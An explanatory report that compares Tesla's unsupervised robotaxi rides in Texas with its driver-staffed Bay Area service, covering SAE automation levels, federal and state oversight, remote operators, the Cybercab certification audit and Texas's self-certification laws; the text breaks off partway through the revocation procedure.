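# Why Tesla's robotaxis run without a driver in Texas but not in California

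## Tesla's two robotaxi services and who regulates them

In January 2026, Tesla was carrying passengers in two places under the name Robotaxi. In Austin, Texas, some of its cars picked people up with nobody in the driver's seat and no Tesla employee elsewhere in the car. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car had a human driver. Both services used the Model Y, a compact SUV with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals.

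The shared name makes the two services easy to confuse. Fortune (2026) reported that on an earnings call that month, Musk put the fleet at 500 robotaxis across Austin and San Francisco, a total that includes cars with and without a human driver. Bloomberg News (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin*, used the word more strictly, describing Austin as the only city with Robotaxi rides and the Bay Area as having a "taxi service". The stricter usage is closer to the way regulators see it, because a person drives the Bay Area cars with help from software, while software drives the Austin cars with no employee aboard. For those Austin cars, the state has to decide what it wants to know about the software before the car sets off.

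### How the two services began

Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, with about ten Model Ys in the south of the city, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. Riders needed an invitation, and most invitations went to prominent online supporters of Tesla. Riders paid a flat $4.20 a ride and could travel between 6 a.m. and midnight, weather permitting. A Tesla employee, called a safety monitor, sat in the front passenger seat on every trip and could stop the car.

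S&P Global called this service "driverless" in a headline that also mentioned the monitors. Strictly speaking, a car is driverless only if an automated driving system operates it and no human in the car is responsible for driving. A car with a monitor therefore qualifies only if the monitor has no such responsibility.

The Bay Area service followed in July 2025, with a driver in the driver's seat. That same month, Musk estimated that half the US population might have access to autonomous Tesla rides by the end of the year. He also said repeatedly during 2025 that unsupervised rides would start before the year was out. Tesla fell far short of the first forecast, and unsupervised rides started about three weeks after the year ended.

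In December 2025 Musk announced that Tesla was testing cars in Austin with no one inside. On 22 January 2026 he wrote on X that rides had started "with no safety monitor in the car", and Tesla's stock rose as much as 4% that day. Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, specified in his own post that "a few" cars in the fleet would run unsupervised and that their share would grow over time. Tesla wrote in its quarterly letter to shareholders, quoted by the electric-car news site Electrek, that it had begun removing the monitor from customer rides "on a limited basis". The letter described the Bay Area operation under the same "Robotaxi" heading.

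Tesla launched unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously.

### What the levels of automation mean

Engineers and lawmakers sort these arrangements with a scale from SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the field by its number, J3016. The scale has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation).

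SAE classifies a driving system by how the human and the system divide the work while the system is on. That work consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. SAE treats the fallback as a separate job, which is to deal with a failure or with conditions the system wasn't designed to handle.

Many drivers already own a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed at the same time. On a highway, it keeps the car in the middle of its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Because the system cannot recognize or respond to everything on the road, the human remains the driver and must watch throughout and take over whenever necessary.

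A typical Level 3 system does all the driving in slow, stop-and-go freeway traffic. The person behind the wheel no longer has to supervise, but must stay ready to take over when the system prompts them to, which it will do when the traffic clears or something breaks.

At Level 4, nobody has to supervise the car or answer a request for help. If the system can no longer carry on, it brings the car to a safe stop, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. Examples include a car that drops its owner at the curb and then parks itself, and a taxi with no one in front. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has offered such taxi rides in the Phoenix area since late 2018. A Level 4 system works only within its operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, times and weather its maker intended it for. Level 5 would have no such limits, but nobody sells a Level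 5 system.

SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the hardware and software perform the entire driving task while engaged. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, offers a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

The SAE levels don't measure how well a car drives, and SAE says explicitly that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2 or Level 3. It gives the example of airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 on closed tracks for decades because nothing gets in their way. A Level 3 system that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is far harder to build.

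According to SAE, no set of tests can determine a system's level. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do. People's roles also stay the same when they neglect them. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep still has the duty to take over. Similarly, software designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during testing, even while a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat, supervises it. The presence of someone behind the wheel in San Francisco therefore does not by itself show what kind of software is running. One also has to know what Tesla designed that software to do and what job it has given the person.

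SAE wrote these definitions as a vocabulary, and they impose no requirements. SAE notes that the roles it assigns are technical, not legal. The definitions gain legal force when a state adopts them, as Texas has. In its *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles defines an automated vehicle as one with an automated driving system capable of Level 4 or Level 5 operation, and cites the April 2021 edition of J3016. Which rules apply to a product therefore depends a good deal on how the company describes it.

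### Tesla's supervised and unsupervised software

Tesla sells its customers a product called FSD (Supervised). FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, but the product is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. Fortune reported that it had 1.1 million subscriptions in 2025, up from 800,000 the year before. In its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K* (2025), Tesla told investors that in customer cars the driver "is responsible for remaining fully engaged in the driving operation". The same report describes Robotaxi as "an autonomous ride-hailing platform".

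Musk calls software that needs no one watching "unsupervised". On an earnings call in January 2025, he said that Tesla would put unsupervised Full Self-Driving (FSD) on the road in Texas and California as early as that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla makes step toward robotaxi services in California. What to know*. Tesla also has a product called FSD (Supervised), which does need a driver, and the similar names make it easy to confuse news about the two. For example, Tesla's list of achievements for early 2026 includes Dutch approval for FSD (Supervised) directly above the unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston.

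SAE advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it both for cars with no driver and for cars in which a system does any part of the driving. It also considers "robotic taxi" too vague.

### Federal standards and state permission

No single American authority licenses a car to drive itself. The work falls to two levels of government.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, writes the safety standards for vehicles, which cover features such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. It does not approve cars before they go on sale. NHTSA contrasts this with many other countries, where an authority must first grant type approval. An American manufacturer self-certifies by formally stating that its vehicle meets the standards, and may then sell it. NHTSA's test procedures are for its own compliance checks. In a December 2020 notice, NHTSA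 (2020) restated that a manufacturer need not design a vehicle so that those tests can be run on it.

Federal oversight mostly comes after vehicles are on the road. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and require a recall, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system or an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes these powers.

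The federal standards include no measure of how well an automated driving system drives. NHTSA requested comments on a possible framework for defining and assessing this in 2020, and in March 2026 it was still analyzing them. Of the eleven rulemakings on automated vehicles that the Congressional Research Service lists, the agency had finished one, on protecting occupants in a crash. Many of the standards were written for vehicles with a human driver and conventional controls. A Model Y has those controls even when no one is using them, so the standards present no particular difficulty for it. They can be a problem for a design like the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, whose prototypes had no steering wheel or pedals. A manufacturer whose vehicles do not comply can petition for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

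States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set the rules on insurance and liability. Where a federal safety standard is in force, Congress lets a state regulate the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only with an identical standard. California therefore could not write its own rule for a Tesla's brake hoses, but it can decide which people or automated systems may drive the car on its streets.

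The arrangement works fairly smoothly when a person drives, because the manufacturer certifies the car and the state tests the driver. When software drives, there is no person to test, and the manufacturer's federal certificate covers the vehicle but not how well it drives in traffic. States have filled that gap with their own rules. By February 2026, 43 of them had passed laws on automated vehicles, which differ on permits, the kinds of operation allowed and whether a backup driver must be in the car. The same Model Y, with the same federal certificate, can therefore face quite different rules in Texas, which relies largely on the company's own statements, and in California, which makes companies earn permits in stages.

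The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced in Congress in February 2026, would override state and local bans on deploying automated vehicles as long as the manufacturer develops a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* describes the bill. When the first Austin cars began carrying the public without a monitor in January 2026, the bill was only circulating as a draft, and state rules governed both of Tesla's services.

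The main regulators of these services are three state agencies. Companies need authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry passengers or goods commercially in vehicles without a human driver. TxDMV could not enforce this requirement until 28 May 2026, four months after Tesla's first public rides without a monitor. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV) issues permits for testing autonomous vehicles and for deploying them. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues permits to companies that carry passengers, whether in limousines or robotaxis.

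A robotaxi company in California needs approval from two state agencies, the DMV and the CPUC, which can approve the same area at different times. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion across the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California in August 2026. The DMV had cleared the same areas the year before. Tesla was much further behind. When it took the monitors out of its first Austin cars in January 2026, it had not yet applied for a California permit to test without a safety driver.

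## What "no safety monitor" meant in Austin

On 22 January 2026, Tesla removed the safety monitor from the front passenger seat of some of its Austin robotaxis, but most of the fleet kept its monitors. Ashok Elluswamy wrote that day of "a few unsupervised vehicles mixed in with the broader robotaxi fleet", according to Levin (2026), in *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years*. Musk has said that the Austin taxis are mechanically identical to customers' cars but run a more advanced version of Full Self-Driving.

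Musk announced that there was "no safety monitor in the car", which did not rule out supervision from outside it. Tesla employees appear to have followed at least one of the first unmonitored taxis in another vehicle. Two months later, Tesla told a US senator that its staff could, in rare cases, drive a robotaxi remotely.

### Five kinds of human oversight

News reports about robotaxis tend to use "safety driver", "monitor" and "operator" loosely, though the people in these jobs sit in different places and have different powers.

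| Role | Where the person sits | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | In the driver's seat | Steer, brake or accelerate at once |
| Safety monitor | In the front passenger seat | Stop the car |
| Chase-car follower | In a separate car behind | Watch, and reach the taxi quickly if it gets stuck |
| Remote assistant | At a screen elsewhere | Advise the software, which goes on driving |
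| Remote driver | At a screen elsewhere | Steer and control speed over a data link |

Tesla has used or authorized all five. Besides the drivers in the Bay Area and the monitors in Austin, some cars in Dallas seem to have had someone in the driver's seat for part of the day until recently. On 11 November 2026, the Model Ys there began running at all hours without a monitor in the driver's seat, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

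### The chase cars

The evidence for chase cars comes from riders' videos. Levin wrote that one video appeared to show a car following an unmonitored taxi. The next day, *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'* (Hurd, 2026) linked to footage from a robotaxi user and credited Electrek with drawing attention to the chase cars. Hurd concluded that Tesla still had safety monitors but had put them in other cars.

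That claim goes slightly beyond what the footage shows. A video of a following car is good evidence that Tesla escorted that ride, but it doesn't show whether the people in the second car could stop the taxi, as a monitor in the passenger seat could, or only watch. It is also unclear how many of the early rides had an escort, or when Tesla stopped providing one.

Whether an escorted taxi is legally driverless depends on what the escort does. Under the SAE definitions that Texas uses, an employee who merely follows the taxi does none of the driving, so the taxi is driverless if its software does all of it. Its status would be less clear if Tesla relied on those employees to spot hazards and stop the taxi, because they would then be doing part of the driving.

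No Texas official had to settle the point in January, because TxDMV could not yet enforce its authorization requirement. A copy of the state record in Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026) shows that Tesla Robotaxi, LLC received its authorization on 14 May 2026, so it was authorized by the time enforcement began. EVMagz (2026) reported that the company had certified its own cars as Level 4.

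The Next Web (2026) asked whether this meant that the same vehicles were more capable in some states than in others. That doesn't necessarily follow, because identical Model Ys can run different software, or the people inside them can have different jobs.

A robotaxi saves money because the company doesn't have to pay a person for every ride. A robotaxi that needs an escort car with at least one employee in it is more expensive to run than an ordinary cab. Waymo, by contrast, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

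Escorted rides are also a weaker test of the whole service. If a Model Y stalls in an intersection, an employee from the chase car can get in and drive it away. The company learns how the software drives, but not how it would handle a stalled car if the nearest employee were several miles away. Hurd expected the chase cars to remain as long as the software sometimes needed human help. They could equally have been a precaution for the first days of a new service, and the January videos fit either explanation.

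### Remote advice and remote driving

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. All seven employ such people. He published the companies' answers on 31 March in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Most of the industry lets remote staff advise a vehicle but not drive it. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, described this arrangement in its reply to Markey, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). When a truck encounters something like an unusual road closure, it can send a request to a specialist, who supplies information or a suggestion. The software then determines whether it can follow the suggestion safely. If nobody replies, the truck performs a safe maneuver on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora's staff cannot steer or brake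 the truck.

Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive its cars, whereas the other six companies said that theirs never do, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*. Tesla wrote that its operators may take direct control "in rare cases" and as "the final escalation maneuver", in a letter quoted by Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, TechSpot reported. That would be enough to move a stuck car out of a traffic lane, but too slow for an ordinary trip across town.

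A low speed limit makes sense because a remote driver sees the road with a slight delay, and commands take time to reach the car. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels a little over four feet at 10 mph and nearly 29 feet at 65 mph. Tesla did not tell the senator its average or longest delay.

Remote advice carries risks too. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, who was not controlling the car. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore a dangerous suggestion.

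None of the seven would disclose how often its remote staff step in. The one partial indication for Tesla comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post highly critical of the company, which found five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. This suggests that the operators do use the power. But crash reports cover only trips with a crash, so they can't show how often someone helps a car on other trips.

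A car with remote assistants can still be driverless, because the software keeps driving. When a remote driver takes over, a person is driving, even if only for a few yards at walking or jogging pace. Tesla's robotaxis therefore seem to be driverless nearly all the time, but only Tesla knows how much remote drivers drive them.

### Getting an unmonitored car

For months after the January launch, a rider in Austin had little chance of getting a car without a monitor because Tesla had so few such cars. The first official count came on 28 May, when new Texas rules began requiring companies to register their automated vehicles. Tesla had 42 in the whole state and Waymo had 577, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Avride, a much less well-known competitor, had 317.

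Musk had said the previous fall that there would be 500 robotaxis in Austin alone by the end of 2025, before lowering expectations. His January total of 500 can't be compared with the Texas count because it included the Bay Area.

Riders would have found fewer than 42 cars in service. *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (EVXL, 2026) reports that Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that follows Tesla's cars, recorded only 20 carrying passengers without supervision in the week to 26 May: 14 in Austin, three in Dallas and three in Houston. InsideEVs reported a figure of 39 from the same tracker at about the same time. Most likely, 39 was the number of unsupervised cars the site had identified, and 20 the number it recorded in service that week. An outside tracker will miss some cars, so the true number in service was probably between 20 and 42.

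The monitors seem to have left the rest of the Austin fleet in August, about seven months after Musk's post. Bonk reported the change cautiously, and the information came from Robotaxi Tracker rather than Tesla. The site's founder had told The Verge what it had recorded over the previous two weeks, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). In January, "no safety monitor" had described only a few cars. If the tracker was right, it became a fair description of Tesla's whole Austin service in August.

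### The Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a gold two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. The company sent out dozens of them, according to Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). Two days earlier, Platform Aeronaut's copy of the state record listed 45 Cybercabs and 269 Model Ys.

The Cybercab limits how Tesla can oversee it. It has no permanent controls for a safety driver to use, and a monitor would take one of its two seats. An employee arriving in a chase car could not simply climb in and drive a stranded Cybercab away, as they could with a Model Y. Tesla therefore has to depend far more on the software and its remote staff.

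The design also conflicts, at least on its face, with some federal safety standards, including one that requires a foot control for the brakes. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, petitioned NHTSA and received approval in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab complied with every standard that applied to it.

NHTSA opened an audit on the day of the launch. Its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency wanted to examine the technical data behind the certification, especially how far Tesla had relied on deciding that certain standards were "inapplicable" to a car without manual controls. The main issue is probably which cars those standards cover. If a rule about brake pedals applies only to cars that a person drives, the Cybercab may comply without one,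 but if it applies to every passenger car, Tesla needed an exemption.

A week later, on 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath. Lambert (2026) put the amount at stake at $139 million in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*. The agency asked about the brakes, the mirrors and the turn signals, which are supposed to cancel when the steering wheel turns back. It also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Removing them afterward could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

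Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It replied, but the published version is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential business information, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion by early December. The rides continued while the audit was open, and in mid-November Tesla began offering the car to buyers, according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026).

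### Registered cars and cars in service

The Texas register grew quickly that fall. Tesla overtook Waymo for the first time on 10 November. Waymo briefly regained the lead, but on 17 November Tesla added 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y in a single batch, bringing its total to 1,507 (773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys) against Waymo's 1,321, according to IT之家. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported that Tesla registered another 285 Cybercabs on 26 November, bringing its Cybercab count to 1,107. The count had been 822 the day before.

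Tesla submits these entries to the state, and a listed car may be carrying passengers, waiting in a parking lot or sitting on a truck. The entries don't specify a city. A video from mid-November showed more than 50 Cybercabs parked in Dallas, where the public could not yet ride in one.

Counts of cars in service are less precise than the register, and lower. In October, Tesla said that more than 300 Cybercabs were in service in Austin, according to EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026). The register listed 573 by the end of that month. When it reached 1,107 in late November, riders had logged only 518 different Cybercabs. That figure is a minimum, since riders won't have logged every car, but the gap suggests that much of the new fleet had yet to carry a passenger.

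In early December, Platform Aeronaut's *Active Fleet Size by Operator* (2026) estimated that Tesla had 1,244 active vehicles in Texas and Waymo had 1,259. If Tesla kept its 734 Model Ys on the register, its registered fleet was by then about 1,840, roughly 600 more than the estimate. Idle cars or a delay in updating the estimate could explain the difference. On these figures, Tesla was well ahead of Waymo in registered cars but about level with it in active ones. By either measure, Tesla's Texas operation was far larger than it had been in May.

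The mileage Tesla reports grew even faster. On its second-quarter earnings call on 22 July, Tesla reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 3 September, it reported 1 million (Dow 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

Tesla's first robotaxi safety report then put the distance at 4.99 million kilometers, or about 3.1 million miles, by 18 October, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). The Chinese site generated this brief with an AI model, so the figure deserves some caution. The brief also lists California among the places covered, so the total may include rides with a person at the wheel. IT之家 gives a more specific figure for Dallas from the same safety report, 608,130 miles without a monitor, second only to Austin.

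On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not explain whether this included supervised rides or testing before paid service began. If the October and December totals measure the same thing, Tesla's cars covered about 150,000 miles a day in the time between them, more than three times their pace in the previous six weeks. The fleet was expanding fast enough to make that possible. But Tesla had called its earlier totals "unsupervised", so the December total may include miles with a safety monitor on board.

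## Texas: the company certifies its own cars

When Tesla took the monitors out of its first Austin cars on 22 January 2026, Texas law did not require any official to have examined the software. The company needed a ride-hailing license, which it had held since August 2025, and its cars had to meet a short list of conditions the legislature wrote in 2017. Texas had since passed a somewhat stricter law, but nobody had to comply with its main requirements until late May.

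| Law | What a robotaxi company needs | On 22 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 2205 (2017) | Cars that meet five conditions, with no permit or filing | Applied, on the most natural reading |
| Ride-hailing law, extended to robotaxis in 2025 | A license from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation | Applied |
| SB 2807 (2025) | An authorization from TxDMV and a plan for emergency crews | In effect, but companies did not have to comply until 28 May |

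### The 2017 law

Senate Bill 2205 (SB 2205) took effect on 1 September 2017 and made it explicitly legal to run a car on Texas roads with nobody in it. It passed the Senate by 31 votes to 0 and the House by 137 to 1. Under the enrolled text, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*, a car may drive itself if it:

- is capable of obeying the state's traffic and motor vehicle laws;
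- has a recording device that the manufacturer installed;
- has an automated driving system that complies with federal law and federal safety standards;
- has a valid registration and title; and
- has the liability insurance, or self-insurance, that Texas law requires.

Only the first condition is about how the car drives, and a company didn't have to show anyone that its cars met it. SB 2205 created no application and put no agency in charge. Owners could choose whether to tell the state that a vehicle was automated, so Texas had no official count of robotaxis until May 2026.

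The House Research Organization's *SB 2205 bill analysis* (2017), written for state representatives before they voted, describes a recording device that may record speed, location, steering or braking. This is closer to an aircraft's black box than to a camera, though news reports, including one in Insurance Journal, often call it a camera. Its main use is to help investigators after a crash.

Traffic law assumes that a car has a driver who can get a ticket. SB 2205 treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, wherever the owner was, and treated the system as licensed. If an unmonitored Model Y had run a red light in January 2026, its operator would have been the software's owner, presumably Tesla, rather than the passenger in the back. The rule applied "solely" to compliance with traffic and vehicle laws and did not settle who would pay if the car injured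 someone.

The law covered only systems that could do all the driving and handle their own failures "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator". It did not cover FSD (Supervised), because the customer has to supervise it. The Austin software qualified if it was as capable as Tesla said.

SB 2205 defined a human operator as a person *in* the vehicle, so on a literal reading Tesla's employees in chase cars or at remote desks were not operators. The legislature almost certainly did not have chase cars in mind, and the software still had to do all the driving.

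### The ride-hailing license

In August 2025 the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation licensed Tesla Robotaxi LLC as a "transportation network company", the legal category that includes Uber and Lyft. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Secures Texas Rideshare Permit for Robotaxi Operation* (2025) explained that Tesla needed the license because the law was due to change on 1 September. Before the change, the ride-hailing law covered only rides with a person at the wheel, and Tesla opened its Austin service in June without a license.

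The right to run a car with nobody in it came from the 2017 law, which Tesla could use without asking either agency. Some reports instead treated the license as permission to go driverless. CBT News' *Texas clears Tesla for statewide robotaxi ride-hailing* said Tesla could now operate with or without human safety drivers. Karoline Leonard, a reporter at the Austin American-Statesman, was closer to the truth when she told Brisbin (2025), in *Tesla gets state permit to operate its robotaxi service in Texas*, that the license "does not qualify the robotaxis as autonomous". She added that Tesla would need approval from TxDMV before it could remove the monitor, but in January 2026 it did not need that approval.

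The license mostly covers how a company sells rides. Under the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 2402. Transportation Network and Delivery Network Companies*, a company must tell riders how it calculates fares, offer an estimate, identify the car that is coming and send a receipt. The licensing department must issue a license to any applicant that meets the requirements and pays the fee.

The same chapter requires a company licensed to carry passengers to run a criminal background check on each person it hires to drive, review their driving record, and reject anyone with more than three moving violations in the past three years. A car that is driving itself is exempt from any provision that by its nature can apply only to a human. The chapter does not replace these checks with any others, so the state does not ask about the software's driving record.

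The 2025 changes added one protection for riders and other road users by applying the insurance rules for ride-hailing drivers to robotaxis. They also exempted automated vehicles from the rule that ride-hailing cars must have four doors, which would otherwise have been a problem for the two-seat Cybercab.

### SB 2807 and its delayed start

By 2025 some legislators thought the 2017 law needed changes. The sponsor of one bill that year told a committee that problems in governing automated vehicles persisted, according to the Texas Legislature's *S.B. 2425 Bill Analysis*. That bill died, but a similar one, Senate Bill 2807 (SB 2807), passed at the end of May. The Senate approved it by 30 to 1 and the House by 96 to 42. To take effect immediately, the bill needed votes from two thirds of all members in each chamber, which meant 100 votes in the House. It therefore took effect on 1 September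 2025 instead.

The main new requirement in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* is TxDMV authorization for commercial driverless service. Section 12(b) postponed compliance with the rewritten chapter on automated vehicles, including this requirement, until 90 days after two state bodies had put their detailed rules into effect. The last of those rules took effect on 27 February 2026, so the compliance date was 28 May. The ride-hailing license is in a different part of Texas law, so Section 12(b) did not delay it.

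SB 2807 rewrote the 2017 conditions but postponed compliance with the new version. Read literally, the law left almost nine months in which none of the conditions applied. The more natural reading is that the 2017 conditions stayed in force until the new ones replaced them, as press accounts of the changeover assumed. On either reading, the January rides needed no authorization from TxDMV.

The legislature gave the two bodies until 1 December 2025 to adopt their rules. Even if the rules had taken effect that day, companies would not have had to comply until 1 March 2026, more than five weeks after Tesla's first unmonitored rides. To apply to those rides, the rules would have had to be in force by late October. TxDMV had the text of its own rules ready by 18 September, but set an effective date five months later.

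The delay also undercut a request that Tesla received before its launch. On 18 June 2025, seven Democratic state legislators asked the company in a letter to wait until September, according to Reuters' *Tesla asked to delay robotaxi launch by Democratic Texas lawmakers* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Tesla robotaxi* reported that the letter followed a safety group's demonstration in which a Tesla illegally passed a stopped school bus and hit child-sized mannequins.

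Transport Topics' *Democratic Lawmakers Try to Delay Tesla's Robotaxi Rollout* (2025) said the new law required several checks before a company could remove the human from the driver's seat. Tesla launched four days after the letter. If it had waited until 1 September, it would have needed the ride-hailing license, but the authorization requirement would still have been almost nine months away.

### What a company tells the state

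In April 2026, TxDMV announced in *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026) that companies could apply for authorization. An applicant gives its contact details, lists each vehicle's identification number, year, make and model, and acknowledges six statements about the vehicles.

Five of the statements closely follow the 2017 conditions. The sixth is that the car can reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a safe stop, if its driving system fails. The 2017 law covered failures only in its definition of a driving system, and SB 2807 made the ability to stop safely a separate condition that a company has to affirm.

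The applicant must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police agency, a plan for emergency crews. The plan must explain how to reach a support specialist while the car is running, how to move and tow the car, and how to tell whether it is driving itself. The department's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 such plans, including one for Tesla Robotaxi. The statute does not require the department to approve the plans.

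Applying costs nothing. The authorization never expires, and lasts until the company loses it.

TxDMV has very little discretion over which applicants it approves. If an application is complete, the agency "shall approve" it, even if its staff doubt that the software is any good. The staff do not ride in the car or give it a driving test. When TxDMV was drafting its rules, a member of the public suggested requiring automated vehicles to pass such a test to get a license. The agency replied that this was outside its authority, according to its *Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), which sets out the rules and the comments on them. For the same reason, it rejected the City of Dallas's request that it collect applicants' crash histories.

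TxDMV also concluded that it could not make companies report major changes to a car's operational design domain, increases in speed, or the removal of driver controls. A company has to update its paperwork only if such a change affects one of the six statements or the emergency plan. A company could therefore expand its robotaxi service from quiet streets to freeways without telling TxDMV, as long as it still considered its statements true.

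### Tesla's authorization

Texas approved 42 of Tesla's Model Ys on 28 May 2026, the day the new requirements took effect, the Miami Herald reported. The approval is based on Tesla's own statement that the cars are Level 4 vehicles.

Tesla gave that word indirectly, at least going by the statute and TxDMV's rules. The six statements refer to an "automated motor vehicle" without mentioning a level of automation. The law defines that term as a vehicle capable of Level 4 or Level 5, so a company that signs the statements in effect declares that its cars qualify. The City of Austin had asked TxDMV to make applicants state the level outright, but the agency again said it had no authority to do so.

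Tesla has told regulators that most of its cars have Level 2 systems, and it has not disclosed how it decided that some of its cars in Texas were Level 4. The Next Web reported that Tesla did not respond when CNBC asked, and Texas law did not require it to explain. SAE's standard leaves the choice of level to the company that designed the system, but Texas attaches legal consequences to that choice and has no procedure for checking it in advance.

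The legal definitions may also explain why Tesla listed so few cars. A company needs an authorization only for vehicles without a "human driver", which SB 2807 defines as someone in the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving, including monitoring the road. A monitor in the passenger seat who watches the traffic and can stop the car arguably fits that definition. If so, Tesla could leave its monitored cars off the register. An outside tracker's count of 39 unsupervised Teslas at about the same time fits this explanation fairly well.

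TxDMV told Austin that remote staff do not count as human drivers because the definition covers only people inside the vehicle. A company therefore can't avoid needing the authorization by having someone monitor the car remotely. TxDMV added that a vehicle is "automated" only if its system can drive at Level 4 or 5 without human intervention, so a company can't use remote staff to make up for software that falls below that standard.

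The Cybercab raises a further problem because one of the six statements is that the driving system complies with federal law, including safety standards. Since September, NHTSA has been auditing whether the Cybercab meets those standards. If it decides that the car doesn't, Tesla's statement to Texas may also be wrong. That could depend on whether a missing brake pedal is a defect in the driving system or only in the rest of the car. Texas's own equipment rules are less of an obstacle. Since 2021 the state has exempted vehicles designed to be driven only by software from rules that exist for the benefit of a human driver, according to the state transportation department's list *Current Texas laws*.

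### What Texas can do about a dangerous car

Under SB 2807, the automated driving system is now the operator while it is on, and any ticket goes to the company that holds the authorization. TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) instead describes the operator as whoever causes the system to engage. The statute would prevail over an information sheet, but a ticket for a Tesla robotaxi should go to Tesla under either definition.

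The Texas Legislature also made it a crime to run a commercial driverless service without an authorization or an emergency plan. The crime is a Class B misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense. It does not cover bad driving by an authorized car, which the state can address through ordinary traffic enforcement or a procedure for taking away the authorization.

TxDMV can start that procedure only if a car is in an unsafe condition and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. Texas law defines this as an injury that kills or creates a substantial risk of death, or that causes serious permanent disfigurement or a long-lasting loss of the use of part of the body. The procedure then runs as follows:

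1. TxDMV sends the company a notice with its evidence and the penalty it has in mind, and allows a reasonable time to fix the problem.
2. The company fixes the problem and certifies that it has done so, explaining what it changed.
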